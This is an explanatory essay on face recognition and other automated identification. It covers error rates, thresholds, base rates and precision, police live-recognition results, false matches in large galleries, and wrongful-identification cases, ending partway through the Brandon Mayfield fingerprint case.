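# Acting on automated identification when targets are rare and mistakes cannot be undone

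## Automated identification and the actions it can trigger

Automated identification uses software to pick out particular people or objects by comparing data from cameras or other sensors with stored records. Police forces use it to identify people in security footage, border agencies to spot people who apply for a visa under a second name, shops to recognise customers they have banned, and armies to find targets. Most of the people and objects these systems examine are of no interest to their operators. Yet operators sometimes act on a result in ways they cannot undo, such as by jailing or deporting someone or firing a weapon.

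Face recognition is the best example for studying this problem because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested hundreds of algorithms on millions of photographs and published their error rates, including rates by demographic group.

Facial recognition does two jobs, usually called verification and identification (Congressional Research Service, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026). In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the software compares their face with a single stored image, as when someone unlocks a phone or is checked against a passport photo. In identification, or one-to-many search, there is usually no claim to check, and the software compares one face with a whole database to find out whose it might be. Errors have different effects in the two jobs. Patrick Grother, a computer scientist at NIST, noted in 2019 that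 a missed match in verification may only mean trying the phone again, while a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop's security camera and wants a name. The still is the probe, the image of an unknown person. The detective submits it for a search of a gallery, a database of enrolled images, each with a name or some other record attached. (A gallery of people whom an agency is looking for is a watchlist.)

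The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes the next steps. A detector finds the face in the probe image, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A neural network then turns the pixels into a template, a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people, whatever the lighting, expression or angle of the head. A comparator then computes a similarity score between the probe's template and one already made from a gallery image, for example from the distance or angle between the two templates treated as vectors. In the simplest design, it does this for every gallery entry and sorts the scores from high to low. Some faster algorithms use an index instead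 of working through the entries one by one.

In an example from NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a search returns scores of 3.142 for Pat, 2.998 for Bob, 1.602 for Ben and 0.707 for Zeke. The candidates the detective sees depend on the maximum number to return and on the threshold, the score at or above which the system reports a match. With a threshold of 3, the candidate list holds only Pat. With a threshold of zero and a maximum of four candidates, it holds all four, and it would hold four names even if the person in the still were not in the gallery.

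A similarity score of 3.142 has meaning only within the algorithm that produced it. Developers choose their own scales. Some run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and the National Academies mention one that runs to 19,000. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) also warns against reading scores as probabilities. A low score is ambiguous too, because it can come from two sharp photographs of different people or from a sharp photograph and a blurred one of the same person.

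### The error rates

Because the scores have no fixed meaning, measuring how often an algorithm is wrong requires testing it on photographs of people whose identities the testers already know. Three rates matter below, and each depends on the threshold.

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons of two different people that score at or above the threshold. If testers compare a million pairs of different people and 100 pairs reach the threshold, the FMR is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. NIST pairs people of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity for this test, which makes it harder than random pairing would.

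The false positive identification rate (FPIR) applies to one-to-many search. Testers search for people who are not in the gallery, so any match is false. The FPIR is the share of these non-mated searches that return at least one match at or above the threshold. If 27 of 1,000 non-mated searches do so, the FPIR is 2.7%. A search counts once whether it returns one wrong person or five.

The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold. If testers search for 1,000 people who are in the gallery and the system misses ten of them, the FNIR is 1%. A search counts as a miss if the right person's score is below the threshold, even if it is the highest score in the gallery.

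These last two examples are close to real results. In its National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluation, the UK's measurement institute tested the Cognitec algorithm then in use in the Police National Database. The testers ran 3,513 searches for enrolled people and 3,914 non-mated searches on a gallery of about 180,000 images, and worked out both rates at five thresholds:

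| Threshold | Enrolled people missed (FNIR) | Non-mated searches with a false match (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

As one column falls the other rises, because raising the threshold removes every candidate whose score lies between the old setting and the new one, true matches along with false ones. The scores of true and false matches overlap, so an operator setting the threshold can only choose which error to have more of. Age, injury and bad photography lower the scores of true matches, while false matches score higher when the two people are lookalikes, siblings or, especially, identical twins.

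This trade-off holds for a fixed algorithm, but a better algorithm can reduce misses without adding false matches. In a NIST test with the threshold set so that 1 in 1,000 non-mated searches gave a false match, an algorithm that the company NEC submitted in June 2018 missed 20.0% of enrolled people, and its October version missed 5.8%. Until a police force upgrades, however, it still faces the trade-off of the algorithm it has installed.

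### Two ways of running a search

NIST distinguishes two modes of one-to-many search, and much confusion about what a "match" means comes from mixing them up.

In investigation, the threshold is zero and the system returns a fixed number of the closest faces in the gallery, which a human reviewer then compares with the probe. Police normally use this method when they search with an image after a crime, a practice known as retrospective face recognition. NIST notes that the FPIR of the software alone is 100%, because a search for anyone outside the gallery still returns candidates. The top-ranked face is only the closest one in the gallery, and the reviewer alone decides whether it belongs to the person in the probe.

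The Cognitec test shows how a good result in this mode can mislead. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for enrolled people, a hit rate of 99.9%. With the same settings, a search for someone who was not enrolled would have returned up to 200 strangers, the list length that the National Physical Laboratory assumed.

Investigators run searches without a threshold mostly because their images are often poor, and a threshold would discard the leads. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred photograph that all but two of the algorithms in a NIST test failed to match. One of the two ranked the right person 16th out of 12 million, and the other ranked them 42nd. That is remarkable for a detective with no other lead, but even the better result placed 15 innocent people above the right person, and the reviewer had to rule out every one of them.

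The other mode, which NIST calls identification, uses a high threshold and little human review. When passengers board an aircraft by face, for example, most people searched are enrolled, so the correct answer is usually one name. In a watchlist search, the correct answer is usually an empty list, because most people who walk past the camera are not on the watchlist. Live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time, needs a threshold because every passer-by would otherwise set off an alarm. A person checks the match only after an alarm. The operator sets the threshold to limit false alarms to a number that staff can handle or that a security policy allows, and accepts the resulting misses.

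Some systems can use both a candidate list and a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Idemia NPL Equitability Report* (2025) describes officers photographing someone with a mobile device and searching a database on the spot. The search returns a candidate list, as a retrospective search does, and the operator can limit it by length, by threshold or by both. A moderate threshold on an investigative search leaves the reviewer fewer wrong faces to choose from, but it can also remove a true match with a weak score. Because a list can be limited by length alone, the first thing to check about a "match" in a police report is whether the face passed a threshold.

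### What can be undone

A false match does no harm until someone acts on it, and the harm depends on the action. One of NIST's examples is a casino that uses face recognition to spot big spenders. A false match there may get a stranger free hospitality, while one in a stadium may get a stranger thrown out or detained.

An action taken on a mistaken identification is irreversible to the extent that nobody can put the person back in the position they were in before it. This depends on the action's effects on the person as well as on whether the formal decision can be reversed. For example, a court can cancel a charge in a minute, but it cannot return the months the accused spent waiting.

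Police questioning someone in the street is one of the more reversible actions. If the match is wrong, the person shows identification, the officer apologises, and the person has lost a few minutes. The stop may also do lasting damage to the person's trust in the police or their standing with anyone watching. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* includes cases in which staff at the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers, sometimes expelled them, and searched an 11-year-old girl because of incorrect matches.

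Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested and held for 11 hours over a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Release ends the detention, but it does not undo the fear or the risk to a pregnancy.

Losses multiply after months in jail, because a detained person cannot work, pay rent or care for children. The Federation of American Scientists also describes a Tennessee grandmother whom police held for nearly six months over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills and lost her home. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, and needed two years to clear his name. Both were freed, which formally reversed the authorities' actions but did not undo the harm.

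Deportation can be harder to reverse in practice than in law. In Nken v. Holder (2009), available from FindLaw, the US Supreme Court held that removal from the country is a serious burden but not in itself an irreparable injury, because people who go on to win their cases can return and regain their immigration status. The government had told the Court that it helped such people come back. The National Immigrant Justice Center's *Nken v. Holder* describes one return for which the government issued the papers only after volunteer lawyers had sent numerous emails and letters and filed a motion in the Court of Appeals. Someone abroad without a lawyer would have little chance of enforcing a right to return. Immigrant rights groups later sued for the documents behind the government's assurance. According to the Center, Judge Jed Rakoff reviewed internal emails and concluded that what the Court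 had heard "may well have been distorted or inaccurate".

Weapons that select targets automatically are the hardest case because they can kill someone by mistake, and nothing can be restored to a person who has died.

The order is approximate. Someone who loses a home during six months in jail may suffer greater lasting harm than someone the government deports and flies back within a week. But a second reason to take the order seriously is that mistakes become harder to discover further along it. A person stopped in the street can show the officer a driving licence. A prisoner can ask a lawyer to find an alibi, a deported person has to do so from another country, and a person who has been killed cannot contest the identification.

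A rule against ever acting on a match would also harm people, and that harm can be irreversible. The Metropolitan Police in London have reported 100 arrests from face recognition with mounted security cameras, including that of a suspect accused of kidnapping. Failing to identify the suspect in such a case might lead to serious harm to a victim.

Before taking any of these steps, an officer, official or commander most needs to know what share of alarms are correct. The similarity score doesn't provide this, and it is the same whether the next step is questioning someone or detaining them. Error rates alone don't provide it either, because the share also depends on how many of the people searched are real targets.

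## How the rarity of targets affects whether an alarm is right

Suppose a live face recognition system scans a million passers-by, of whom 100 are on the watchlist. Its hit rate is 90%, so 90 of the 100 set off an alarm. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people also set one off. Officers get about 1,090 alarms, of which 90 are correct, so the system's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8.3%.

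About 92% of the people flagged in this example are not on the watchlist, even though the system wrongly flags only one unlisted person in 1,000. An officer who hears the second figure may conclude that anyone flagged is 99.9% likely to be on the watchlist. That conclusion confuses the share of unlisted people who are flagged (0.1%) with the share of flagged people who are unlisted (about 92%). Psychologists call this error the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how rare the targets are.

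If a better algorithm cuts the false positive rate to 0.001% and keeps the same hit rate, the same crowd produces about 90 true alarms and 10 false ones, and precision rises to 90%. In general:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The hit rate here is one minus the FNIR. Because each passer-by counts as one search, the false positive rate is the FPIR.

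An agency can also work backwards from the precision it needs. If an alarm led directly to an irreversible action, the agency might want 999 of every 1,000 alarms to be right. With 90 true alarms, the system could then make only 0.09 false ones among 999,900 people, or about one for every eleven crowds of this size. That requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 11 million.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

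Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answers with less arithmetic when it is written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a passer-by is a target before the system reports anything. In the example they are 100 to 999,900, or about 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false positive rate, or how many times as likely an alarm is for a target as for anyone else. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the odds that an alarm is right.

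| False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Odds that an alarm is right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 1 to 11 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 90,000 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 in 11 million | about 10 million | 999 to 1 | 99.9% |

An alarm from the first system is strong evidence because it multiplies the odds that the person flagged is a target by 900. But those odds started at 1 to 10,000, so the person is still probably not a target. If the crowd held ten targets instead of 100, the odds in every row would be ten times worse, even with the same software.

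The odds form also shows which error rate matters more for precision. Raising the hit rate from 90% to a perfect 100% increases the likelihood ratio by only a ninth, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. (These are averages over all alarms. One with a score far above the threshold is usually stronger evidence than one that barely reaches it.)

Stefan Axelsson made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Intrusion detection software reads a network's activity logs and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that generates a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so only about 20 records in a million are worth an alarm.

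Even if the software caught all 20, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would add ten false alarms, so a third of the alarms would be wrong. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, the share of correct alarms would fall only from 67% to 58%. But a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms alongside the 20 real ones. Axelsson concluded that a system's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks. The network was hypothetical, but the argument applies wherever attacks leave traces in only a tiny share of the records.

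### Why accuracy and ROC curves hide the problem

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is close to useless when targets are rare. The first system in the example gets 998,990 of its million decisions right, an accuracy of 99.9%, although most of its alarms are false. A system that never raised an alarm would find none of the targets but would have a higher accuracy, 99.99%.

Engineers often compare systems with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The curve is good for comparing two algorithms on the same test, but it doesn't show how rare targets are. The hit rate covers only targets and the false positive rate only non-targets, so the curve looks the same whether targets make up half the crowd or one person in a million. A linear scale also makes low false positive rates hard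 to tell apart. On a plot ten centimetres wide, rates of 0.1% and 0.001% both lie within a tenth of a millimetre of the left-hand edge, though in the example the first gives a precision of 8.3% and the second 90%. A logarithmic scale would separate the two points but would still leave out the base rate.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the hit rate. The two systems would have the same recall, but one would appear near the bottom of the plot and the other near the top. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot When Evaluating Binary Classifiers on Imbalanced Datasets* (2015), Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier simulated classifiers on one data set with 1,000 targets and 1,000 non-targets, and on another with 1,000 targets and 10,000 non-targets. The ROC curves were the same for both data sets, but the precision-recall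 curves were lower for the second.

Precision-recall curves can also mislead, because their precision values depend on the base rate in the test. If half the people in a test were targets, the first system would have a precision of 99.9%. Estimating its precision in the street requires recalculating with the base rate expected there.

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) showed how a test with a respectable ROC result can still make a bad screening programme. It reviewed the polygraph tests that the Department of Energy was using to look for spies among staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. A hypothetical example in the report assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

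If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, about 200 for each spy caught. If they set it so that only 39 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. The committee concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees.

At the first setting, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, so the likelihood ratio is five. With prior odds of 1 to 999, that is too low to make someone who fails likely to be a spy. If detectives gave the same test, with the same accuracy, to a group of suspects, half of them guilty, five out of six people who failed would be guilty because the base rate would be higher.

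### Live face recognition in use

Police forces have published enough results from live face recognition to check this reasoning on real crowds, with the largest body of data coming from London. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the force's cameras scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports 2,077 alerts in total, so 2,067 were correct.

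The Metropolitan Police's log of individual deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), has more recent figures. Its entries from 6 January to 16 October add up to about 2,880 alerts among 4.65 million faces, with 17 alerts confirmed as false. The force counts about 50 alerts as true even though officers never confirmed the person's identity, and about a dozen others are not in any category. If all the alerts in both groups were false, precision would still be about 97%.

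Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the results of a trial that ended on 31 October 2026, after 100 deployments. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) summarises Essex Police's own report on 38 deployments.

The exception is a trial that British Transport Police, the railway force, began at London stations in February 2026. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that by September the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match, and that no arrest had come directly from the technology. The force had told Jaffer (2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*) that no alert had led to a confirmed match.

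| Deployments | Faces scanned | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London streets, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | 99.5% |
| London streets, January to October 2026 | about 4.65 million | about 2,860 | 17 | 99.4% |
| Essex, October 2023 to February 2025 | 383,356 | 60 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 283 | 9 | 96.9% |
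| London railway stations, from February 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Police forces reply to critics that a strict threshold makes false alerts so rare that nearly all alerts are right. Four of the five rows support this. It would have been wrong in 2020, when 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false, but that share had fallen to 0.56% by 2025, according to deployment records examined by South West Londoner, a local news site. The argument that live face recognition must mostly flag the wrong people because wanted people are rare no longer fits the evidence from London.

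Police forces tend to publish a false alert rate that is a share of all the faces scanned, which does not show how likely an alert is to be right. The Metropolitan Police reported a rate of 0.0003% and Western Australia's force 0.00065%. By the same measure, the rail trial's rate was 0.0002%, the lowest of the three, although the only match reported from it was wrong.

### The base rate behind the police results

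On London's streets in 2024–25, about one face in 1,500 set off a correct alert and about one in 300,000 set off a false one. That is about 200 correct alerts for each false one, so about 99.5% of alerts were correct.

The share of faces that set off a correct alert is the base rate multiplied by the hit rate. Nobody knows either number separately, because there is no record of wanted people the cameras miss. If the hit rate was 90%, about one passer-by in 1,300 was on the watchlist. That is about eight times the base rate in the example of a million passers-by, and the false positive rate here is about a third of the lower rate in that example.

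With a false positive rate of 1 in 300,000 and a hit rate of 90%, precision depends on the base rate as follows:

| People on the watchlist | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 270 passers-by | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2,700 | 99% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 270,000 | 50% |
| none | 0% |

The police are right that most of their alerts can be correct if they search places where people on the watchlist are fairly common. According to the Metropolitan Police's log, nearly all deployments were aimed at crime hotspots. Even there, the system's precision is below the 99.9% that an agency might want before doing something it could not undo.

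Western Australia's rate of correct alerts was lower than London's, at one for every 4,900 faces, and its rate of false alerts was about twice as high. At the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, its cameras scanned 223,749 faces and gave 15 alerts. Western Australia Police Force did not publish how many were false. At the trial's average rate of false alerts per face scanned, one or two of the 15 would have been false, or roughly 10%, compared with 3% of alerts across the whole trial. A family fair probably attracts fewer wanted people than a crime hotspot, so an alert at the fair deserves more doubt.

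### When no target walks past

The rail trial is easiest to understand when compared with a Metropolitan Police pilot that used fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, the force reported that more than 470,000 people had passed the cameras, with one false alert and over 170 arrests. The rail trial scanned a similar number of people and also produced one false alert, but that alert was its only result.

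Differences in the software do not explain this. The forces used algorithms from the same supplier, NEC, and British Transport Police's *Frequently asked questions* gives the trial's threshold as 0.64, which is also the setting in the Metropolitan Police's log. At the rate seen in the street deployments, 500,000 passengers would have set off about 300 correct alerts.

One explanation is that hardly anyone on the watchlist passed through the stations. Jaffer reports that the list was the force's own and limited to serious offences such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Officers at the stations arrested four people wanted by other forces, but without help from a face match. A wanted person who is not on the watchlist is not a target for the system, so they don't add to the base rate.

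The other explanation is that people on the list did pass and the cameras missed them. The force said that the railway presents "a unique set of operational challenges", and it had set the threshold high to avoid misidentifying people. The published results don't show which explanation is right, but the effect on precision is the same, because halving the hit rate removes as many correct alerts as halving the number of targets and doesn't change the number of false ones.

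If there are no targets, every alarm is false, because prior odds of zero stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. A better algorithm would only make these alarms rarer. The officer who receives one cannot tell from the screen that it is false, because an alert at a station where no listed person has passed all day can have the same score as a correct one in Croydon.

### Who the system flags, and for what

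Even when most alarms are right, the few mistakes may fall more on some groups than others. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London in 2024–25 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Metropolitan Police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on who walked past the cameras. Suppose everyone was equally likely to set off a false alert. If half of the passers-by were black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would fall on black people about 5% of the time. If a quarter were black, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, since people are more likely to resemble someone of their own ethnicity. Ten cases are too few to settle whether the algorithm treats groups differently, but calling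 the result insignificant means little without saying what it was compared with.

The consequences for these ten people were mild. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The force says it has arrested nobody because of a false alert.

Precision also depends on what counts as a target. An alert is correct if the person flagged is the person on the watchlist, but many people are on watchlists for reasons other than arrest. In Western Australia, 146 of the 283 correct alerts identified registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to, and ten concerned people whose welfare the police wanted to check. The trial led to 122 arrests, or 42% of all alerts, compared with 46% in London in 2024–25. For arrests, the relevant base rate is the share of passers-by whom the police have grounds to arrest, and precision is well below 97% or 99%.

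The Metropolitan Police's watchlist held roughly 15,000 to 19,000 entries in 2026. Adding people to a watchlist can raise the base rate, but it also adds faces that unlisted passers-by might resemble, so a longer list can produce more false alerts as well as more correct ones.

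## How false matches increase with database size

The Metropolitan Police's watchlist is short compared with the galleries used in retrospective searches, which may hold millions of faces. A false match rate that causes few problems with a short list can produce a false match in nearly every search of a long one.

### From one comparison to a whole gallery

Suppose an officer searches for someone who is not in the gallery. Each comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, and the search returns nobody only if all N comparisons do, where N is the number of gallery entries. If the comparisons are independent, their probabilities multiply, so the chance of at least one false match is:

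FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) also gives a shortcut, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which works when the FMR is far smaller than 1/N. With an FMR of 1 in 10 million, the two formulas give:

| Gallery entries | N × FMR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 19 million | 1.9 | 85% |

The shortcut is almost exact in the first row and slightly too high in the second. In the third it still gives the average number of false matches per search, but it exceeds 1, so it can't be a probability. To keep the largest gallery's FPIR to 1 in 1,000, the algorithm would need an FMR of about 1 in 19 billion.

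Verification thresholds are far looser than that. The biometrics company Aware's manual, *Comparison Scores*, gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 as typical for one-to-one matching. At that rate, 9.5% of non-mated searches against a gallery of 1,000 would produce at least one false match, and each non-mated search against a gallery of a million would produce about 100.

The same arithmetic applies to live face recognition. The Metropolitan Police had 17 false alerts in 2026, using a watchlist of roughly 17,000 entries. If false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the watchlist, a list of 19 million would have produced about 19,000.

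### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a false match with one entry doesn't make a false match with another more or less likely. Real galleries break this assumption in a small way when they hold several photographs of one person, because a stranger who resembles one of the photographs will probably resemble the others. (The formula also uses a single FMR, although the rate differs between demographic groups.)

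The algorithm's design can matter more. The formula fits algorithms that simply compare the probe with every entry, but NIST warns that a significant minority work differently. Some normalise the scores, adjusting them after the search to account for the rest of the gallery, and others search an index. The FPIR of some of these algorithms stays flat as the gallery grows. NIST therefore advises testing one-to-many search separately instead of predicting its errors from one-to-one results.

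Aware's software, for example, normalises search scores to account for gallery size. Its one-to-one score is the negative logarithm of the FMR, so an FMR of 1 in 10 million gives a score of 7. In a search, the software subtracts the logarithm of the gallery size from this score. A gallery of a million reduces the score by 6, from 7 to 1, which is equivalent to an FPIR of 1 in 10. A fixed threshold then gives roughly the same FPIR whatever the size of the gallery. But the subtraction also lowers the scores of true matches, so more of them fall below the threshold as the gallery grows.

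### The closest wrong face

Without a threshold, the FPIR is 100% whatever the size of the gallery, but the top-ranked stranger tends to look more like the probe as the gallery grows.

The top score is the highest of N scores, so adding an entry can raise it but never lower it. By the formula, in half of all non-mated searches of a 1,000-entry gallery, the top candidate has a score that only about 1 in 1,400 pairs of different people would reach. With 19 million entries, the figure is about 1 in 27 million. A detective who has never seen two strangers look so alike may take the resemblance as proof, even though the search went through millions of strangers to find it. A witness who is later shown the same face may make the same mistake.

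### Testing whether the person is enrolled

Systems usually use a threshold to reject people who are not in the gallery, but the right threshold depends on the quality of the photograph. Two related groups of researchers have looked in the candidate ranking for signs that a person is in the gallery.

In *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) judged whether the top-ranked person was the right one by checking where that person's other enrolled photographs ranked. The wrong person may rank first because of an expression, a beard or the lighting in one photograph. Their other photographs probably lack that feature and should rank much lower, while the right person's other photographs should rank near the top.

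The researchers ran two searches for each probe, one with the person's photographs in the gallery and one without them. They trained a small neural network to predict whether the person was in the gallery, using the ranks of three further photographs of the top candidate. They tested four face recognition models on mugshots of about 9,000 people and a smaller university collection. On unaltered photographs, accuracy ranged from 87.8% with FaceNet, the oldest model, to 98.6% with AdaFace, a newer one designed for poor images. When the researchers shrank the probes to 28 by 28 pixels, accuracy with FaceNet fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

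On unaltered photographs of African-American men, AdaFace was right 97.7% of the time with the new test and 71.4% of the time with a threshold. This comparison favors the new test because the researchers had set the threshold to allow a false match in only 1 in 10,000 searches, so nearly all the errors with the threshold must have been misses. A looser threshold would have scored better.

The method also needs extra photographs of the top candidate, and many people in a police gallery may have only one. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each demographic group and each type of image damage. A police force would find it hard to choose among these networks for a real photograph with several faults.

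Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, tried a method that works with one photograph per person. They searched with ten copies of AdaFace, trained on the same data from different random starting points, and treated the person as enrolled only if all ten ranked the same identity first. The copies should all rank the right person first if that person is enrolled, but they tend to rank different lookalikes first otherwise.

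They tested 2,123 black men from the same mugshot collection, with galleries of 2,500 to about 13,000 people and four levels of image quality. They compared the consensus test with a threshold fixed in advance on good photographs and with an ideal threshold, reset for each gallery and image quality using the correct answers. No police force could do the latter. These are the results for a gallery of 12,926 people with two photographs each:

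| Probe and method | Enrolled people accepted | Others accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good photo, consensus | 100% | 6.1% | 16 |
| Good photo, either threshold | 99.8% | 0.2% | about 500 |
| 14 by 14 pixels, consensus | 33.0% | 1.6% | 21 |
| 14 by 14 pixels, ideal threshold | 64.4% | 34.9% | 1.8 |
| 14 by 14 pixels, fixed threshold | 0.9% | 0.0% | not calculable |

Consensus is therefore useful for very poor images, where even the ideal threshold provides almost no evidence, but it is worse than an ordinary threshold for good ones. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches with good photographs, and 100 of the people pictured are enrolled in the database. Consensus would accept all 100 along with about 55 strangers, so about a third of the names would be wrong. The ordinary threshold would accept only about two strangers. On poor images, a fixed threshold misses nearly every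 lead, but this failure is fairly safe because it produces almost no false matches.

Pangelinan and colleagues also report that the name was correct in 97–100% of the cases accepted by consensus. That figure appears to count only enrolled people, since any name returned for someone who is not enrolled is wrong.

The researchers blurred or shrank good photographs, tested one demographic group and used ten nearly identical models. As the gallery grew from 2,500 to 12,500 people, the system rejected strangers slightly more reliably, perhaps because with more lookalikes available, the models were less likely to all pick the same one. A gallery of millions might contain a lookalike close enough that all ten models would pick it, but the researchers leave open whether that would happen.

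### Does searching a database weaken a match?

Statisticians long disagreed about a similar problem with DNA. Suppose a stain at a crime scene has a DNA profile that one person in a million shares by chance. This random match probability plays the same role as the FMR. A million people are equally likely to have left the stain, and 10,000 of them are in a police database. A search finds one man who matches and rules out the other 9,999.

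The US National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996) recommended multiplying the random match probability by the number of people in the database. Searching a database of 10,000 people gives 10,000 chances of a coincidental match, so a probability of 1 in a million becomes 1 in 100. On this view, a match is much weaker evidence when the suspect was found through a search.

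David Balding and Peter Donnelly disagreed in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search* (1996). They asked how likely this particular man was to be the source, compared with everyone else who might be. The search cleared 9,999 alternatives and left 990,000 people untested, of whom 0.99 would match by chance on average. The odds that he is the source are therefore 1 to 0.99, a probability of 50.3%. The search makes the case against him slightly stronger, because if the police had picked him at random and tested only him, 999,999 people would have remained untested and the probability would have been 50.0%.

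The two calculations concern different claims. The Council's figure of 1 in 100 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 100 for the claim that *someone in the database* left the stain. The prior odds of that claim are 10,000 to 990,000, or 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 100 gives 100 to 99, which is 50.3% again. The results conflict only if someone combines the Council's weaker evidence with the much smaller prior odds for one particular man, which lowers the probability twice for the same reason, that he is one of many people in the database.

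Balding and Donnelly better explain how strong the match is as evidence. If the database held all one million people, the Council's adjustment would turn 1 in a million into 1 in 1 and make the match worthless as evidence, even though the search had ruled out everyone else. But the Council had good reason to be cautious, because a juror who hears "one in a million" may think the man is almost certainly guilty, when the probability that he left the stain is about a half.

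The prior odds account for most of the difference between a suspect found by a search and one found by detectives. If the odds that a suspect left the DNA were already 1 to 10 based on witnesses and phone records, a DNA match would raise them to 100,000 to 1. A man found only through the database has an equally strong match but no other evidence against him, so his odds start at about 1 to a million.

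Face searches gain less than DNA searches from ruling people out. A clear difference between two good DNA profiles can exclude someone, but a low face-match score may only mean that the photograph was bad. The person being sought may be among the thousands whom the search appears to have ruled out.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries for help. The FBI's computer searched a database of fingerprints from tens of millions of people and returned 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

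According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), an FBI examiner decided that the print was Mayfield's, a second examiner verified it and a unit chief agreed. Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings. On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had compared the prints and reported a negative result. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, a person the authorities can detain to secure testimony.

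On 19 May a court-appointed fingerprint expert also decided that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May. *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), from the same office, gives his time in custody as 14 days. The FBI apologised to him and his family.

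Daoud's prints were not in the FBI's database, so every candidate was wrong, but Mayfield's print was very close. The Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that ten of the details used to identify Mayfield also helped other examiners to identify Daoud. These were places where a ridge ended or split, and they had similar positions in both men's prints, with the same number of ridges between them. The court's expert said he had never seen or read of prints from two people sharing even eight such details, which many American laboratories treated as a comfortable standard.

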